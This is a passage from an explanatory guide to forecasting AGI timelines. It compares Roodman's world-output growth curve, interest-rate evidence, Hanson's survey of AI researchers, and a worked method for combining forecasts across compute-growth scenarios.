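A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, objected that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and can't have a sensible probability. Davidson's partial answer is that it makes little difference whether a trial is a year or a month if the forecaster sets m from the chance of success over several decades. The assumption of a constant chance is also unrealistic, but when Davidson tried versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, the central figure rose only from 4.2 percent to between 5.4 and 6.9 percent. The method still assumes a sustained research effort, so even 2.6 percent might be too high if a stall in scaling led funders to abandon the field.

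### Twelve thousand years of economic growth

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) extrapolates a much older trend, the growth of the world economy. Yearly world output, in 1990 dollars, rose from perhaps $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $74 trillion in 2019, and growth tended to speed up as the economy got larger.

One explanation is that a larger economy can invest more in new ideas, which make everything else more productive. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If all four inputs double, output quadruples, because twice the resources are twice as productive. With four times as much to invest, the economy then adds four units to each input instead of one. This raises each input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold, from 4 to 36.

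Growth of this kind can reach infinity on a definite date. Roodman's projected figures lie close to the curve

Y = c/(T − t)^1.8

where Y is world output, t is the year, c is a constant and T is the year in which output becomes infinite. The growth rate is then 1.8/(T − t), which rises as T approaches. After adding random shocks to the model, Roodman found a median T of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives 2047.

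Output can't actually become infinite, so Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge. On the fitted curve, growth would pass 30 percent a year around 2040.

Recent growth has been slower than the curve implies. With T at 2047, growth in 2020 should have been 1.8/27, or 6.7 percent. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year. If we keep the shape of the curve but start from 3.7 percent, T is 49 years after 2020 instead of 27, or about 2069. Starting from 2 percent, which is closer to growth in rich countries, moves T to 2110.

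The curve fits poorly because it assumes that a feedback between population and technology never stopped. For most of history, better technology led to more people, who had more ideas. Roodman notes that this pattern has reversed in the last century or so, as people in most of the world became richer and had fewer children. AI systems that do research could restore the feedback by acting as extra people. But AI would then have to arrive before growth could take off, so the curve can't be used to predict when AI will arrive.

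In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and jokingly predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that has just passed. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020. A forum post, *How does David Roodman’s world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, converts Roodman's curve into dates for transformative AI but recommends against using it for prediction. The post defends the more modest use of rebutting the claim that such a transformation would be inconsistent with history.

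Roodman's estimate needs none of the four premises. It depends instead on the continuation of a different trend, which already seems to have weakened.

### What interest rates imply about investors' expectations

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore propose using long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) to forecast transformative AI, which they define as AI that either raises economic growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. A simple version of the theory is

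r = ρ + θg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and θ is how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose that ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1, ordinary growth is 2 percent and there is no risk of extinction. The ten-year rate is then 3 percent. If investors were sure that AI would raise growth to 30 percent after five years, growth would average 16 percent over the decade and the rate would be 17 percent. If they gave this a 20 percent chance, the price today of a bond that pays $1 in ten years would be

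0.8 × e^(−0.3) + 0.2 × e^(−1.7) ≈ $0.63

which is a yield of about 4.6 percent. A 50 percent chance would raise the yield to 7.7 percent. Even a moderate chance of transformative AI within a decade should therefore be visible in bond prices.

Real rates were far lower when Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a blog post. The American ten-year rate was 1.6 percent, and in 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of minus 2.4 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect a high probability of transformative AI for at least 30 to 50 years. They also allowed that markets might be inefficient, with investors badly underestimating AI.

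Since then the ten-year rate has nearly doubled. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) gives 2.92 percent for November 16, 2026, and Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) gives 2.95 percent for early December. In the example above, a rise this large, if caused entirely by AI, would correspond to a 17 percent chance of explosive growth starting in five years. But nobody has shown that AI caused any of it. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) finds that this year's increase in ten-year rates is mostly an increase in real rates, but does not give a cause. Government borrowing or AI companies' demand for money to build data centres could raise real rates even if no investor expected explosive growth.

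A more serious problem is that news about AI seems to lower interest rates rather than raise them. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier.

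In the simple theory, this means good news about AI made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also suggest other explanations, such as that AI might enrich people who save a large share of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds, or improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

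Other economists had already questioned how much one can infer from a single interest rate. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households whose share of AI labour depends on their wealth when the technology arrives, and finds that interest rates rise substantially beforehand. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model, also by Maresca, in which good news about AI can *lower* yields. Until economists agree on the direction of the effect, neither the low rates of 2021 nor the higher rates of 2026 are strong evidence about timelines.

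The theory includes none of the four premises, but investors may hold any of them. A bond trader who has seen METR's graph, for example, may simply be extending its trend. Company spending is even less independent of scaling. Sarma and colleagues treat the more than $300 billion a year that large technology firms invest in AI infrastructure as a sign of real conviction, though they note that some firms may spend mainly because they fear falling behind. This spending pays for scaling, so it can't be evidence of AGI without scaling.

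### How far researchers think they have come

The economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfields had covered in the previous twenty years. A typical answer, for 1992 to 2012, was 5 percent. At that pace, the whole distance would take 400 years. Hanson's collected answers imply about 372 years, which would put human-level ability around 2380.

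The method doesn't require benchmarks, so it avoids the usual form of the measurement premise, but researchers' impressions take the place of test scores. It doesn't avoid the other premises, although the calculation contains no figure for computing power. In those twenty years, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. If "the same pace" includes the same growth in computing power, then over 372 years it would grow by a factor of

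1,000^(372/20) ≈ 10^56

By comparison, Cotra estimates that the evolution of the human brain took about 10^41 operations in total. AGI seems unlikely to need that much more computation than evolution did, unless the obstacle is something other than computing power.

The fraction completed may also grow exponentially rather than linearly. If it doubled every twenty years, going from 5 percent to 100 percent would take about 86 years, compared with 380 years under linear growth. Hanson also asked only a convenience sample. Other surveys that used the method, including AI Impacts' own, produced much shorter timelines, but their respondents, like Hanson's, were describing years in which computing power was growing. An estimate that doesn't assume scaling would require asking a different question, such as how far the field would have come with the computers of twenty years ago.

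### How much these estimates can support

Most of these estimates differ from the scaling-based dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a European assessment that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. The calendar-year calculation gives less than a 3 percent chance by 2036, and Hanson's original answers imply a date in the 24th century. The evidence from interest rates is unclear. Only Roodman's date is close, and it is for an economic explosion, which would probably come some time after AGI.

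Roodman's rough agreement adds very little support. His curve is fitted to output up to 2019 and would have given 2047 whether or not AI scaling was about to stall, so it can't help distinguish those possibilities. The calendar-year calculation's disagreement is also weak evidence, because the calculation would give the same low figure just before AGI arrived. Forecasters can still use it as a cautious starting point for a future in which scaling has failed and the familiar trends no longer apply, without letting it override evidence about the present.

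### Combining forecasts without counting a premise twice

A forecaster can combine different methods by first separating the possible futures. Suppose the question is whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2035. The forecaster defines three cases, for example by whether effective compute grows until then at about its recent rate (persistence), clearly more slowly (slowdown) or clearly faster (acceleration). The forecaster uses each method to estimate the probability of AGI in each case, averages the estimates within each case, and then combines those averages, weighting each case by how likely it is.

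Here are three invented methods. The last column is the single figure that each would normally publish:

| Method | Persistence | Slowdown | Acceleration | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Task-length extrapolation | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Expert panel | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The compute model and the extrapolation both assume persistence, so their published forecasts are the same as their figures for that case. The experts' published forecast already allows for a slowdown. They give persistence a 40 percent chance, a slowdown 50 percent and acceleration 10 percent, and their forecasts for those cases are 45, 20 and 70 percent. Their published forecast is the weighted average, 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.35.

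A plain average of the published forecasts is 0.62. It treats all three as unconditional, although two of them are answers to the question "what if the trend continues?" Now suppose that, after looking at the evidence on chips, money and data, the forecaster gives persistence a probability of 0.5, slowdown 0.35 and acceleration 0.15. The combined probability is

0.5 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.54

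The difference grows as more methods share the premise. Adding two more extrapolations identical to the one in the table raises the plain average to 0.69 and the combined figure to 0.58. As more are added, the plain average approaches 0.80, as if the trend were certain to continue. The combined figure can't exceed 0.65, because the added methods don't change the weights on the cases.

Weighting by case can raise the forecast as well as lower it. With probabilities of 0.5 for acceleration, 0.3 for persistence and 0.2 for slowdown, the forecast would be 0.67, which is higher than the plain average. The forecaster can also account for news about the trend by changing these probabilities, without rebuilding a model. If they shifted to 0.1 for acceleration, 0.2 for persistence and 0.7 for slowdown, the forecast would fall to 0.39.

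The procedure only prevents one premise from being counted twice. Methods can still share data or copy one another within a case, so near-copies should count as one. All the methods must forecast the same milestone. Some can't give a forecast for every case by themselves. For example, extending METR's trend line gives no forecast for a slowdown without a model of how compute affects the trend, such as the one Whitfill, Snodin and Becker added.

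The calendar-year calculation can help in the slowdown column. For the nine years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035, it gives 9/378, or 0.024. If the forecaster weights it equally with the other three methods in that column, the average for a slowdown falls from 0.25 to 0.19, and the combined forecast falls from 0.54 to 0.52.
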